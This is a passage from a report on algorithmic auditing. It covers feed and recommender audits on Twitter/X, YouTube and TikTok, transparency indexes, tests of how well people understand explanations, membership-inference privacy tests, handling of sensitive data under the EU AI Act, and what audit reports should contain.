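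Diversity is harder to define. In *End-user Algorithmic Auditing for Music Discoverability*, Porcaro, Gómez and Catarci ask whether listeners come across culturally diverse music that they were not looking for. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment with a "diversified" feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The feed reduced users' exposure to toxic content without spoiling their enjoyment. A feed could easily be diverse in one of these senses but not the other.

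An auditor can combine several metrics into a weighted total, or set a minimum for one and maximise another. Burke and colleagues illustrate the second method with a simulated shop that recommends the most profitable items that meet a minimum predicted customer rating. A very high minimum leaves the shop few profitable items to choose from, and a low one leads customers to reject its suggestions. The shop's profit peaked with a minimum of 4.5, but a customer might well prefer a higher one. Reporting each group's score separately shows such differences, which a single total would hide.

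### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested an engagement ranking against users' own wishes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. This chronological baseline accounted for the possibility that people see angry tweets because they follow angry accounts.

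Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. Both differences are small. An auditor who published only the overall figure would have concluded that the algorithm served users a little better than a chronological feed.

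An earlier version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* gives percentages for the political tweets:

| | Chosen by the algorithm | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| Expressed hostility to political opponents | 46% | 38% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 50% | 48% |
| Came from the other side | 16% | 11% |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile with the theory that algorithms trap people in "filter bubbles" of agreement. Twitter's algorithm showed people more of the other side than they would have seen without it, and the tweets it chose were angrier.

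Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and half of those had been selected by engagement. A platform with a larger supply might find civil tweets from opponents that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

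A comparison at one point in time can't show how ranking changes what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the supply of messages for everyone. If people had already learned from Twitter's algorithm to write angrier tweets, the extra anger would appear in both lists, and the difference between them would understate the algorithm's effect. The same data can also serve a different stakeholder. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reanalyses it by account to measure which political accounts gain or lose visibility.

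### Users' values and X's feed

A later audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the platform, now called X, promotes posts that fit its users' values. The researchers surveyed 715 American users in autumn 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. They then used a language model to label the values in posts from the accounts these users followed, and calculated which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

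People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The average correlation between a user's values and those in the posts available from these accounts was 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match. The average correlation with the values the algorithm promoted was −0.15. The next table gives the results by party, along with the same measure for posts that users themselves reacted to.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
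|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People often reply in order to argue, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. There is less evidence for this explanation than for the mismatch itself. The researchers had 961 reactions with value labels, from 149 people. Only 6.8% of reactions were replies, which would be about 65. They say the mechanism still needs to be tested in an experiment. In a replication, the correlation between promoted values and users' values was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

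A mismatch in values also doesn't prove that a post was unwelcome. Somebody who cares little for tradition may still want to read about a court ruling on it. Milli and colleagues' question about individual tweets comes closer to measuring whether users want to see a post. But asking users for their general impression of the feed would have missed part of the mismatch, because participants believed X's algorithm matched their values better than it did.

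When the study appeared in August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies. He said that X had changed this a month earlier by giving predicted replies 15 times more weight if the post came from a friend, and that posts designed to provoke had become far less common as a result (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). Outsiders would struggle to check this from published code, because all the weights in the release that Bekavac and Mayer examined defaulted to zero. The audit describes the feed as it was in 2024.

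### Do YouTube's buttons work?

Users can also state a preference by pressing a button. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* compared the effects of four YouTube controls in a randomised experiment with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers used a Mozilla tool in which they could reject a video by clicking "Stop Recommending". Mozilla counted a later recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the person had rejected. Research assistants and a machine learning model judged the resemblance.

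| Control | Bad recommendations prevented | Left out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

The "Not interested" button was the plainest way for these users to say what they wanted, but it had the least effect. Three months after one volunteer removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch, similar medical horror stories were still appearing.

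Bonggolto reported in *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* that a YouTube spokesperson replied that the study did not take into account how the company's systems work. YouTube could reasonably argue that "Not interested" refers to one video, and that hiding everything similar would remove things people want. The dispute would then be about the criterion, because Mozilla measured whether the button keeps similar videos away, and YouTube may never have promised that. But people who press it and get more of the same have some reason to feel misled. In Mozilla's survey of 2,758 people, participants said that the controls seemed to change nothing.

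### Is stated preference a sound standard?

Economists have usually trusted what people do over what they say, because answers to a survey may not predict behaviour and may reflect what people think the researcher wants to hear. An experiment by Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, gives some support to the opposite view. They trained one recommender to predict which news article a person actually wanted to read and another to predict which one the person would ideally want to read. They then tested the recommendations on 6,488 people. In 2,504 cases the two recommenders would have chosen different articles:

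| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |

People who received the "ideal" article were also willing to pay about 19% more for the service, which suggests that clicks are a poor guide to what people value on reflection. However, users' answers depend on the question. In the table, "Did you enjoy it?" and "Did it make you better off?" favour different recommenders, although both measure stated preferences. An auditor should therefore settle the wording before collecting data and publish it with the result. The study covered only one article per person and feelings immediately after reading it, so it doesn't show whether "ideal" articles would remain appealing if people received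 them regularly.

The auditor also has to decide whose answers count most. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a poll in which Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. The chronological feed wins if each person counts equally, but weighting answers by hours of use might reverse that result. Heavy users may prefer the algorithm because they have grown used to it, or they may use social media heavily because they like the algorithm.

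Ranking by stated values is technically possible. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked people's own feeds by a chosen value, and participants could tell the result from their usual feed more often than chance. But Epstein warns in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that such feeds might do little more than echo personal tastes.

A more serious limit is that users' stated preferences don't account for harm to other people, or even to the users themselves. Milli and colleagues' third list gave people the tweets they asked for, which still included attacks on their opponents. A teenager with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more dieting videos. Stated preference is a fair test of a platform's claim to show people what they want, but a claim that the feed is safe needs a separate measure of harm, which users' satisfaction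 cannot offset.

### Separating personalisation from noise

Some audits measure how much a system personalises its results. Two people may see different search results because the search engine uses information about them, or because it updated its index between their searches. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) developed a way to distinguish these causes, using data from 2012 and 2013. The team included Christo Wilson, who later audited pymetrics.

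They recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users, whose browsers ran 80 searches each. Whenever a participant's browser sent a search, two fresh accounts with almost no history sent the same one at the same moment. Any difference between the two fresh accounts had to be noise, so:

personalisation = share of results that differ between the user and a fresh account − share that differ between the two fresh accounts

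By this measure, personalisation affected 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing, and was more common lower down the page. Much of Google's personalisation showed people nearby branches of a shop. A high figure is therefore not a sign of either harm or good service.

To find out what triggered personalisation, the researchers created accounts that differed in one feature. Their gender test used one male account, one female, one "other" and a second female account as a control. They ran 120 searches a day from each account for 30 days. Of the features they tested, including age, browser and search history, only being logged in and the location of the user's IP address made a measurable difference. Search engines have changed a great deal since then, so these findings are out of date, but using a control account is still useful.

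The researchers compared lists of results using the Jaccard index and Kendall's tau. The Jaccard index is the number of results that two lists share, divided by the number of distinct results across both. Two lists of ten that share eight results score 8/12, or 0.67. Kendall's tau measures how similarly the lists are ordered. It is the number of pairs of results that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In a pilot test, two identically configured browsers got almost the same results (a Jaccard index of 0.998) in a somewhat different order (a tau of 0.88). Without a control, an auditor might have mistaken this difference in order for personalisation.

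To remove some noise in advance, all of the accounts searched at the same time, from neighbouring internet addresses and through the same data centre. They waited 11 minutes between searches because a Google search could influence the next one for about ten minutes. For example, someone who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters saw the chain's shops in Hawaii.

Feeds are harder to control. A recommender responds to past activity, so nobody can run exactly the same experiment twice, as AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) points out. Two identical accounts may also start to receive different recommendations if one happens to get a dieting video on the first day and the script watches it, so one control pair is too few. Suppose an auditor runs 20 pairs of accounts that differ only in stated age, and 41%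 of their recommendations differ. If 20 pairs of identical accounts differ in 35% of recommendations, age accounts for about 6 percentage points. The auditor still has to check that this gap is large compared with the variation from pair to pair.

### Fake accounts and real users

Even a well-controlled test with sock-puppet accounts can disagree with data from real people. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran hundreds of automated accounts on TikTok, each with a programmed interest. Within 30 minutes, an account that lingered on sad videos was getting large amounts of depressing content. AlgorithmWatch reports that Finnish researchers repeated the experiment later that year and found no rabbit hole.

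Scripts differ from people in ways that could affect the result. A script with one interest keeps watching, whereas a person gets bored, follows a friend's link or stops to sleep. Scripts also usually run in a web browser, while most people use the mobile app, where recommendations may differ. The most important difference is that people choose what to look for. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led them there. An audit whose scripts only follow recommendations can't detect arrivals through subscriptions or outside links.

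Auditors can combine the two approaches by basing scripts on real people. For example, a script could copy a volunteer's viewing history and then follow only the platform's recommendations. If the script and the volunteer then watched very different videos, the volunteer's own choices would probably explain part of the difference.

Data from real users has its own bias, because people who install an auditor's browser extension are unusually interested in audits. This bias matters less in an experiment like Mozilla's, which compared volunteers with other volunteers, than in an estimate of what the average user sees. Clément Henin, a researcher interviewed by AlgorithmWatch, prefers the personal data that European law lets people download from most online services, provided the auditor can anonymise it and recruit a representative sample.

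A sock-puppet test shows what the platform would show a teenager who watched every dieting video to the end. Viewing histories from real teenagers show how many of them behave like that and what they see. If the test finds a rabbit hole but the histories contain few cases, both findings can be correct, and a regulator may still want the platform to protect those few teenagers.

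## Measuring transparency and privacy

An auditor who studies a teenager's viewing history can learn what a platform recommends, but also a good deal about the teenager. Transparency and privacy can therefore conflict, and companies sometimes give privacy as a reason for keeping auditors out. An auditor needs ways to measure both to judge such cases.

### Three kinds of disclosure

A company can disclose that it uses a system, how the system works, or the reasons for a particular decision.

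| What the company discloses | Who needs it most | How an auditor can score it |
|---|---|---|
| That it uses the system | Affected people, who can't challenge a tool they have never heard of | Share of affected people who know about it |
| How the system works | Buyers, regulators, researchers and auditors | Checklist or index |
| The reasons for one decision | The person concerned, and staff who have to act on the decision | Tests of whether people understand the explanation and whether it is true |

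The supermarket could publish a long technical description of its résumé-ranking tool without telling applicants that it uses one. A notice deep in the privacy policy achieves little if nobody reads it. An auditor could record that the notice exists, but would learn more by asking fifty recent applicants whether software had ranked them.

### Checklists and indexes

A transparency index counts how many of the facts on a checklist a company has disclosed. The best-known index covers developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources that went into a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

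Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers gathered information on the other six, using AI agents to search and checking the results by hand. Companies could then respond and clarify their practices.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 41, or about 36 without IBM. The average had risen sharply in 2024 and then fell, but the method changed each time:

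| Edition | Companies | Average score | How the researchers got their information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | They collected what was already public |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports and could disclose new facts in them |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers covered six |

The 2025 edition also had new indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, notes that the researchers set stricter criteria for several of them. The scores before and after the 17-point fall are therefore not directly comparable, but some of the fall did come from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest.

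Every indicator counts equally, so disclosing how much water a training run used adds as much to the score as disclosing whether the training data overlapped with the test questions. No company adequately disclosed that overlap, though this information would matter far more to a vendor choosing a model to read résumés. A single missing item can be decisive. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable models with downloadable weights came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A model that met every other requirement would still get a high total.

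A high score also partly reflects effort, since companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. The score measures what a company discloses, not how well it behaves. An auditor who relies on a disclosed fact still has to check that it is accurate.

### Do people understand the explanation?

Asking people whether they understand an explanation is easy but unreliable. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard showing how fairly a program suggested job vacancies to different groups. How well participants felt they understood the dashboard depended on their prior familiarity with the subject and did not match their test scores.

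The test had three kinds of question: fact questions about terms, simulation questions in which participants predicted what the system would do, and articulation questions in which they explained something in their own words. Most of the nine questions were open-ended, because people can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question or recognise it without being able to produce it. The median score was 39.6% before participants used the dashboard for three tasks and 43.2% afterwards. They had completed a tutorial before the first test, which may be one reason the gain was small.

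Yet most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group. The dashboard worked for that purpose, but someone who has to choose between fairness measures needs to understand them. The auditor should therefore test people on the task they will have to do.

Test conditions also affect the result. In *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), participants read an explanation of a recommendation and answered multiple-choice questions after it had disappeared from the screen, so their scores partly measured memory. A rejected applicant can reread a rejection letter, so an auditor testing that letter should let participants see it while they answer.

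People can also read too much into an explanation. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about an AI model that assessed requests for a higher credit card limit. Participants usually understood what the explanations showed, but when asked for something the explanations did not contain, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. For example, some judged a factor's importance from a chart of how the prediction would change with that factor. More explanations did not reliably correct the mistake. In a second study with 316 people, a chatbot that pointed out what an explanation could not show, and then supplied a more suitable one, helped people recognise unsupported conclusions.

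A good test therefore includes some questions whose correct answer is "I can't tell from this". Suppose the supermarket tells an applicant that a career gap lowered their rank. The auditor could ask the applicant whether filling the gap would have got them an interview. An applicant who answers "yes" has misunderstood the explanation, because other factors might still have kept them out of the top fifty.

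### Is the explanation true?

People can understand an explanation and still be misled by it. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) used sock-puppet accounts to check whether the reasons TikTok gives users for recommending a video were true. Some accounts liked videos, shared them or followed people, and others did none of these. The researchers saved the recommended videos with TikTok's explanations, then compared each explanation with information about the video and the account's activity.

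TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never commented on anything. Many other explanations conflicted with the accounts' behaviour. Explanations always included generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country".

The researchers could check TikTok's explanations without seeing its code because they knew what their own accounts had done. But they could not learn from this method why TikTok had chosen the videos, or why its explanations were wrong. The 34% figure covers one false reason given to one account, so it is not an error rate for TikTok's explanations in general. A user misled by a false explanation might stop commenting on a certain kind of video in order to see fewer of them, which can't help if comments were never the reason.

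The result may also be out of date. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier audits, mainly of what triggers personalisation, and found that results often held only for a short time. The work took about nine person-months. They also asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts, and found that the recommender may have ignored some of the accounts' likes and follows. An auditor checking the reason "You liked similar videos" should therefore compare it with the platform's records as well as the script's own log. Lost records could not explain the false reason about comments, because there were no comments to record.

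An accurate explanation can still leave out what matters. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, collected ads from 201 Facebook users, along with Meta's answers to "Why am I seeing this ad?" For most ads that were clearly local, the answer mentioned no specific local targeting. The researchers suspect this is because Meta's AI increasingly chooses the audience, so advertisers no longer specify criteria that Meta could report.

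The supermarket's auditor can also test whether the tool's stated reason for a ranking affected that ranking. If the tool attributes a rank of 180th to a lack of shop experience, the auditor adds two years of shop experience to the résumé and resubmits it. If the résumé still ranks 180th, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

### Testing how much data a system collects and shares

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping no more personal data than a purpose requires. The auditor lists every type of data the tool uses, why the tool needs it and when the company deletes it. The vendor then retrains the tool without each type in turn, as in the test of economy described under accuracy. The parties should agree beforehand how much a type of data must improve accuracy to justify keeping it, or the vendor can defend keeping every type by pointing to tiny gains. They should also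 test removing some types together, because if postcode and distance to the store contain much the same information, removing either one alone will have little effect on accuracy, but removing both might lower it considerably.

A tracking test is used to detect data going from a website to other companies. The auditor opens the site in a clean browser and records every outside company that the browser contacts. Castleman and Korolova used a free tool called Blacklight to confirm that certain advertisers' sites contained Meta Pixels, pieces of code that report visitors' activity to Meta. The supermarket's auditor could also apply for a job under an invented name and search the browser's outgoing traffic for that name. This test will miss data that the supermarket's own servers send to another company later. To find those transfers, the auditor needs access to the servers' records or to the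 supermarket's contracts with the companies.

### Was a record in the training data?

A system can reveal personal data even if nobody shares the data itself. If a model was trained on a cancer clinic's records, learning that someone's record was among them reveals something about that person's health. A membership test measures this risk. The auditor takes some records from the training data and some similar ones that were not in it, looks at how the system responds to each, and guesses which ones the model was trained on. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records the auditor correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other records the auditor mistakes for training records.

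*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains how this relates to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect a system's output. The limit has two parameters, ε and δ. Including a record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. "The auditor guesses that the record was included" is one such result, so:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

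Rearranging this gives a minimum for ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the TPR is 0.30, the FPR is 0.05 and δ is close to zero. Then ε is at least ln(6), or about 1.8. A higher ε means weaker privacy. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) also applies a corresponding formula to the auditor's "not included" guesses, ln((TNR − δ) / FNR), and keeps the larger result. Here the second formula gives about 0.3, so the result is still 1.8.

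These figures do not account for sampling error. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) accounts for it by using a low estimate of the TPR and a high estimate of the FPR. The following table applies this method to the first formula, with at least 95% confidence overall.

| | 100 records of each kind | 1,000 records of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "included" guesses | 30 | 300 |
| Wrong "included" guesses | 5 | 50 |
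| Low estimate of TPR | 21.2% | 27.2% |
| High estimate of FPR | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| Minimum ε | 0.6 | 1.4 |

If the vendor had promised an ε of 1, only the larger test would show that it broke the promise. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) explains that a minimum above the claimed value shows a violation at the stated confidence. But if the vendor had promised an ε of 3, neither test would confirm that it kept the promise, because a more skilful auditor might have guessed better. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) describes the goal of a privacy audit as refuting a guarantee. It also points out that the usual calculation requires independent samples. Guesses about 1,000 records may not be independent if they all come from one trained model.

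Most vendors' customers will want to know what the result means for a person. If half of the people an attacker was curious about were in the data, about 86% of the attacker's "included" guesses would be right, compared with about 6% if only 1% of those people were in the data.

### Bias audits need sensitive data

To compare how a tool treats groups, the auditor has to know who belongs to which group. Privacy rules discourage companies from collecting that information, especially about race and health. There are four main ways to deal with this.

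| Method | Who holds the sensitive data | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Whoever runs the survey | People who don't answer may differ from those who do |
| Inferred proxy | The auditor, as a file of guesses | Wrong labels |
| Trusted intermediary | An outside body, such as a statistics office | Records that don't match, and groups too small to report |
| Cryptographic audit | Whoever held it already | The test or its data may be unsuitable |

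**Self-report** gives the most accurate labels for applicants who answer, but those who expect discrimination may be the least willing to answer. The auditor can look for signs of this by comparing the tool's selection rates for applicants who answered and those who left the question blank.

American auditors often use **inferred proxies**, estimating race from surname and neighbourhood instead of asking people. This works badly for people who changed their name when they married, have a mixed background or live in a mixed area. Random errors make disparities look smaller. Suppose a tool selects 28% of 500 Black applicants and 40% of 500 white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. If the proxy mislabels a fifth of each group as the other, the measured rates are 30.4% and 37.6%. The ratio rises to 0.81, and the tool appears to pass the four-fifths rule.

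Errors in the proxy can also exaggerate a disparity. If the tool penalises certain postcodes and the proxy uses those postcodes to identify Black applicants, the auditor will count some penalised white applicants as Black. Asking a small sample of applicants for their race would show how often the proxy is wrong and in which direction.

**A trusted intermediary** receives the tool's decisions from the company and the sensitive data from another source, matches them by code and returns only totals for each group. A result for a group of three people may still reveal what happened to each of them. The dashboard that Verheyden and colleagues tested hides results for such small groups, which helps protect privacy but could conceal discrimination against a small group defined by a combination of traits.

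**Cryptographic audits** let a company prove something about a model without revealing the model. The main tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines as a way to prove a statement to another party without revealing anything except that it is true. A vendor could prove that its hidden model selects men and women at similar rates on a given set of résumés, though the guarantee depends on the assumptions behind the proof. The auditor should choose the résumés after the vendor has committed to a version of the model, so that the vendor can't tailor the model to the résumés or the résumés to the model.

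*Certified but Private* (2026) describes several such systems. FairProof checks fairness in individual cases, while FairZK and OATH use totals to check it across groups. These proofs mainly protect trade secrets, since somebody still has to supply each person's race or sex. A related technique, secure two-party computation, can hide the auditor's data from the company as well as the model from the auditor. One version assumes that the company's server follows the agreed procedure, but a company under investigation might not comply.

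For the supermarket, a voluntary survey is the best place to start. The cryptographic methods are more useful when neither side trusts the other, and when the question is narrow enough to state as a calculation.

### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so an employer needs only an ordinary legal basis to use them.

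Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception that let providers (vendors, in this report's terms) of high-risk systems use special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

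| Who wants to use the data | Original AI Act | Article 4a |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of a high-risk system | Covered | Covered |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Not covered | Covered |
| Vendor or deployer of another AI system | Not covered | Covered |
| Auditor with no contract | Not covered | Not covered |

Hiring tools count as high-risk, so the supermarket can now rely on the exception, as its vendor already could. Lawmakers reasoned that deployers can also cause bias, and that systems outside the high-risk category, such as some that assess applications for permits, can shut people out of public services. Article 4a allows the newly covered groups to use the exception but does not require them to look for bias.

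The conditions require the company to show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must also replace names with codes or protect identities in a similar way, limit access, record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The supermarket should therefore begin with name-swap tests on invented résumés. If it suspects a bias that those tests miss, such as a penalty for career gaps, it has a reason to use real data.

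In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies urged lawmakers to limit the exception clearly and allow it only where strictly necessary, National Law Review reported. The final text requires strict necessity for everyone it covers. The GDPR otherwise still applies under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A separate proposal to amend the GDPR itself, COM(2025) 837, was still pending when the National Bar Council of Attorneys-at-Law analysed it in February in *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

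The hardest condition for auditors to meet is that no "other parties" may receive or access the data. A contractor working on the company's premises and under its instructions might not count as another party, but Article 4a leaves this unclear. A trusted intermediary would have a weaker case, and an independent auditor would need a different legal basis, such as each applicant's explicit consent. The exception therefore helps most with first-party audits, which are the least independent. A company could reduce the problem by running the auditor's code on its own computers and releasing only the totals.

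### When can a company refuse access?

So far, privacy has been something the auditor measures, but a company can also cite privacy or trade secrecy as a reason for refusing access. Privacy as a measure and privacy as a reason for refusal need separate treatment, because a vendor that refuses access may still have a tool that leaks applicants' data, and opening its files to an auditor need not put any applicant at risk.

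A refusal is reasonable if disclosure would probably cause a specific harm and no safer form of evidence would answer the auditor's question. If only the original material would answer it, somebody has to weigh the harm against the importance of the question. The supermarket's auditor might meet these refusals:

| Request | Reason for refusing | Is the refusal justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' names and addresses | Privacy | Usually, if codes are enough to match the records |
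| Each applicant's sex and rank, without names | Privacy | Rarely, because the auditor can work on site or run code there |
| The model's weights, to compare selection rates | Trade secrecy | Usually, because the auditor can compare the outputs |
| The model's weights, to check for manipulated answers | Trade secrecy | Less often, although the auditor may be able to inspect them under supervision |
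| Selection rates for each group | Trade secrecy | No, because totals reveal almost nothing about how the tool works |

In the simulations by Goyal and colleagues, access to a model's internals did little to improve estimates of a fairness gap but helped detect manipulation, so the two requests for weights have different answers.

The auditor should also ask whose interest the refusal protects. Applicants can choose to waive their own privacy, and some may want the audit to go ahead, so the auditor can ask for their consent or consult their representatives. Trade secrecy protects the company, but the auditor can test how much secrecy a business needs. Wan and colleagues found that IBM disclosed six kinds of information that none of the other twelve companies disclosed. This weakens any claim that no developer could reveal this information without serious commercial harm, though IBM sells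 mainly to businesses and a rival with different customers might lose more.

The company should not be the only one to judge whether its refusal is justified. A regulator or a neutral expert could inspect the disputed material and decide what the auditor needs. A tracking test may also help. If it shows that the supermarket already lets an advertising company collect applicants' details, the supermarket will struggle to explain why an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement can't see them.

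## Reporting the result and getting it acted on

Most people who rely on an audit read only the report, or one sentence from it on the vendor's website, and never see the data. The report therefore needs enough detail for a rejected applicant, a regulator or another supermarket thinking of buying the same tool to judge whether its conclusion answers their question.

### A checklist for the report

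The examples below come from an imaginary audit of the earlier supermarket case, in which the tool shortlisted women and men equally but the recruiter hired 6 women and 14 men.

| What the report should state | Example |
|---|---|
| Auditor, and any other business with the companies | A consultancy that sells nothing else to the supermarket or the vendor |
| Who paid, and on what terms | The supermarket, in instalments that did not depend on the result |
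| Scope, version and exclusions | Version 4.2, the shortlists from March and the resulting hires, but not the later performance of new staff |
| Access | A test account and the records of 500 applicants, but no code |
| Criterion and metric, who chose them, when and why | An impact ratio of at least 0.8 for the top fifty, which the supermarket's lawyers chose before the test because regulators use it |
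| Result, with its uncertainty | 1.00 for women compared with men (95% interval 0.59 to 1.69) |
| Results under other metrics | 0.43 for hires (95% interval 0.17 to 1.10) |
| What anyone withheld or changed, and whether it mattered | The vendor removed a description of its training data, which did not affect the conclusion |
| Expiry date | Twelve months from now, or as soon as the vendor changes the model |
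| Who has to respond, and by when | The head of human resources, within 60 days |

The second metric reveals the gap in hiring, although with only twenty hires it could be due to chance.

Lam and colleagues set a lower minimum. They require the report to state whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. They suggest adding the scope, a statement on independence, a summary of the work and the level of assurance. In financial auditing, "limited" assurance means roughly that the auditor found no sign of a problem, while "reasonable" assurance means that the auditor did enough work to say the accounts are sound. They don't list results under other metrics, so a company could include everything they list and still publish only its most favorable result.

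### Opinion, score or narrative

| Form of conclusion | Example | Reader it serves best | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail opinion | "The tool meets the criteria" | Someone with a yes-or-no decision, such as a buyer | Who chose the criteria, and how narrowly the tool passed |
| Graded score | "2 out of 5 for explainability", or one of the assurance levels proposed for frontier AI | Someone comparing products or following one over time | Which faults lowered the score |
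| Narrative finding | "The tool ranks carers lower because it counts months without a job" | The engineer who has to fix the fault, or an applicant who wants to know what happened | How the tool compares with others |

Lam and colleagues designed their "criterion audit" to produce an independent auditor's opinion on whether a system meets a published list of conditions drawn from a law or standard. The auditor must be able to verify each condition, and the system complies only if it meets all of them. The company submits documents, and the auditor checks that they are truthful, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes a report and issues a certificate with the outcome.

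In the version they develop in detail, the company runs the bias tests and the auditor evaluates that work. They argue that this keeps the auditor impartial, since auditors who ran the tests would have to judge their own work. But they concede that testing by the auditor may guard better against rubber-stamping.

For New York City's law on hiring tools, they wrote 14 criteria. Eight cover how selection rates are compared between groups, the only analysis the law explicitly requires. Three cover whether somebody at the company is accountable for bias, and three cover whether the company has assessed the risks. These last six can improve the statistics. For instance, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters rarely look beyond the first page of candidates, the auditor can ask whether the selection rate takes that into account.

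The main objection to a pass is that it hides the choice of criterion. The 14 criteria, as worded, require the company to disclose its impact ratios but set no minimum ratio. A company with a large disparity could apparently pass if it documented the disparity carefully. A buyer who read that the tool had "passed an independent bias audit" would probably assume the auditor had found little bias.

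Lam and colleagues can reply that the criteria are public, so readers can look them up. Few will, so it is safer to state the criterion in the opinion. "The March shortlists met the four-fifths rule for women and men" is harder to misread than "The tool passed". Auditors could also borrow the "disclaimer of opinion" from financial auditing, a statement explaining why the auditor is giving no opinion. It would suit the supermarket's figure for hires, which is based on too few people to support a pass or a fail.

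All six co-authors worked for BABL AI, which sells these audits, but they admit that companies can shop around for a lenient auditor. They also admit that an auditor who follows stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose business.

### A standard that did not ensure the right tests

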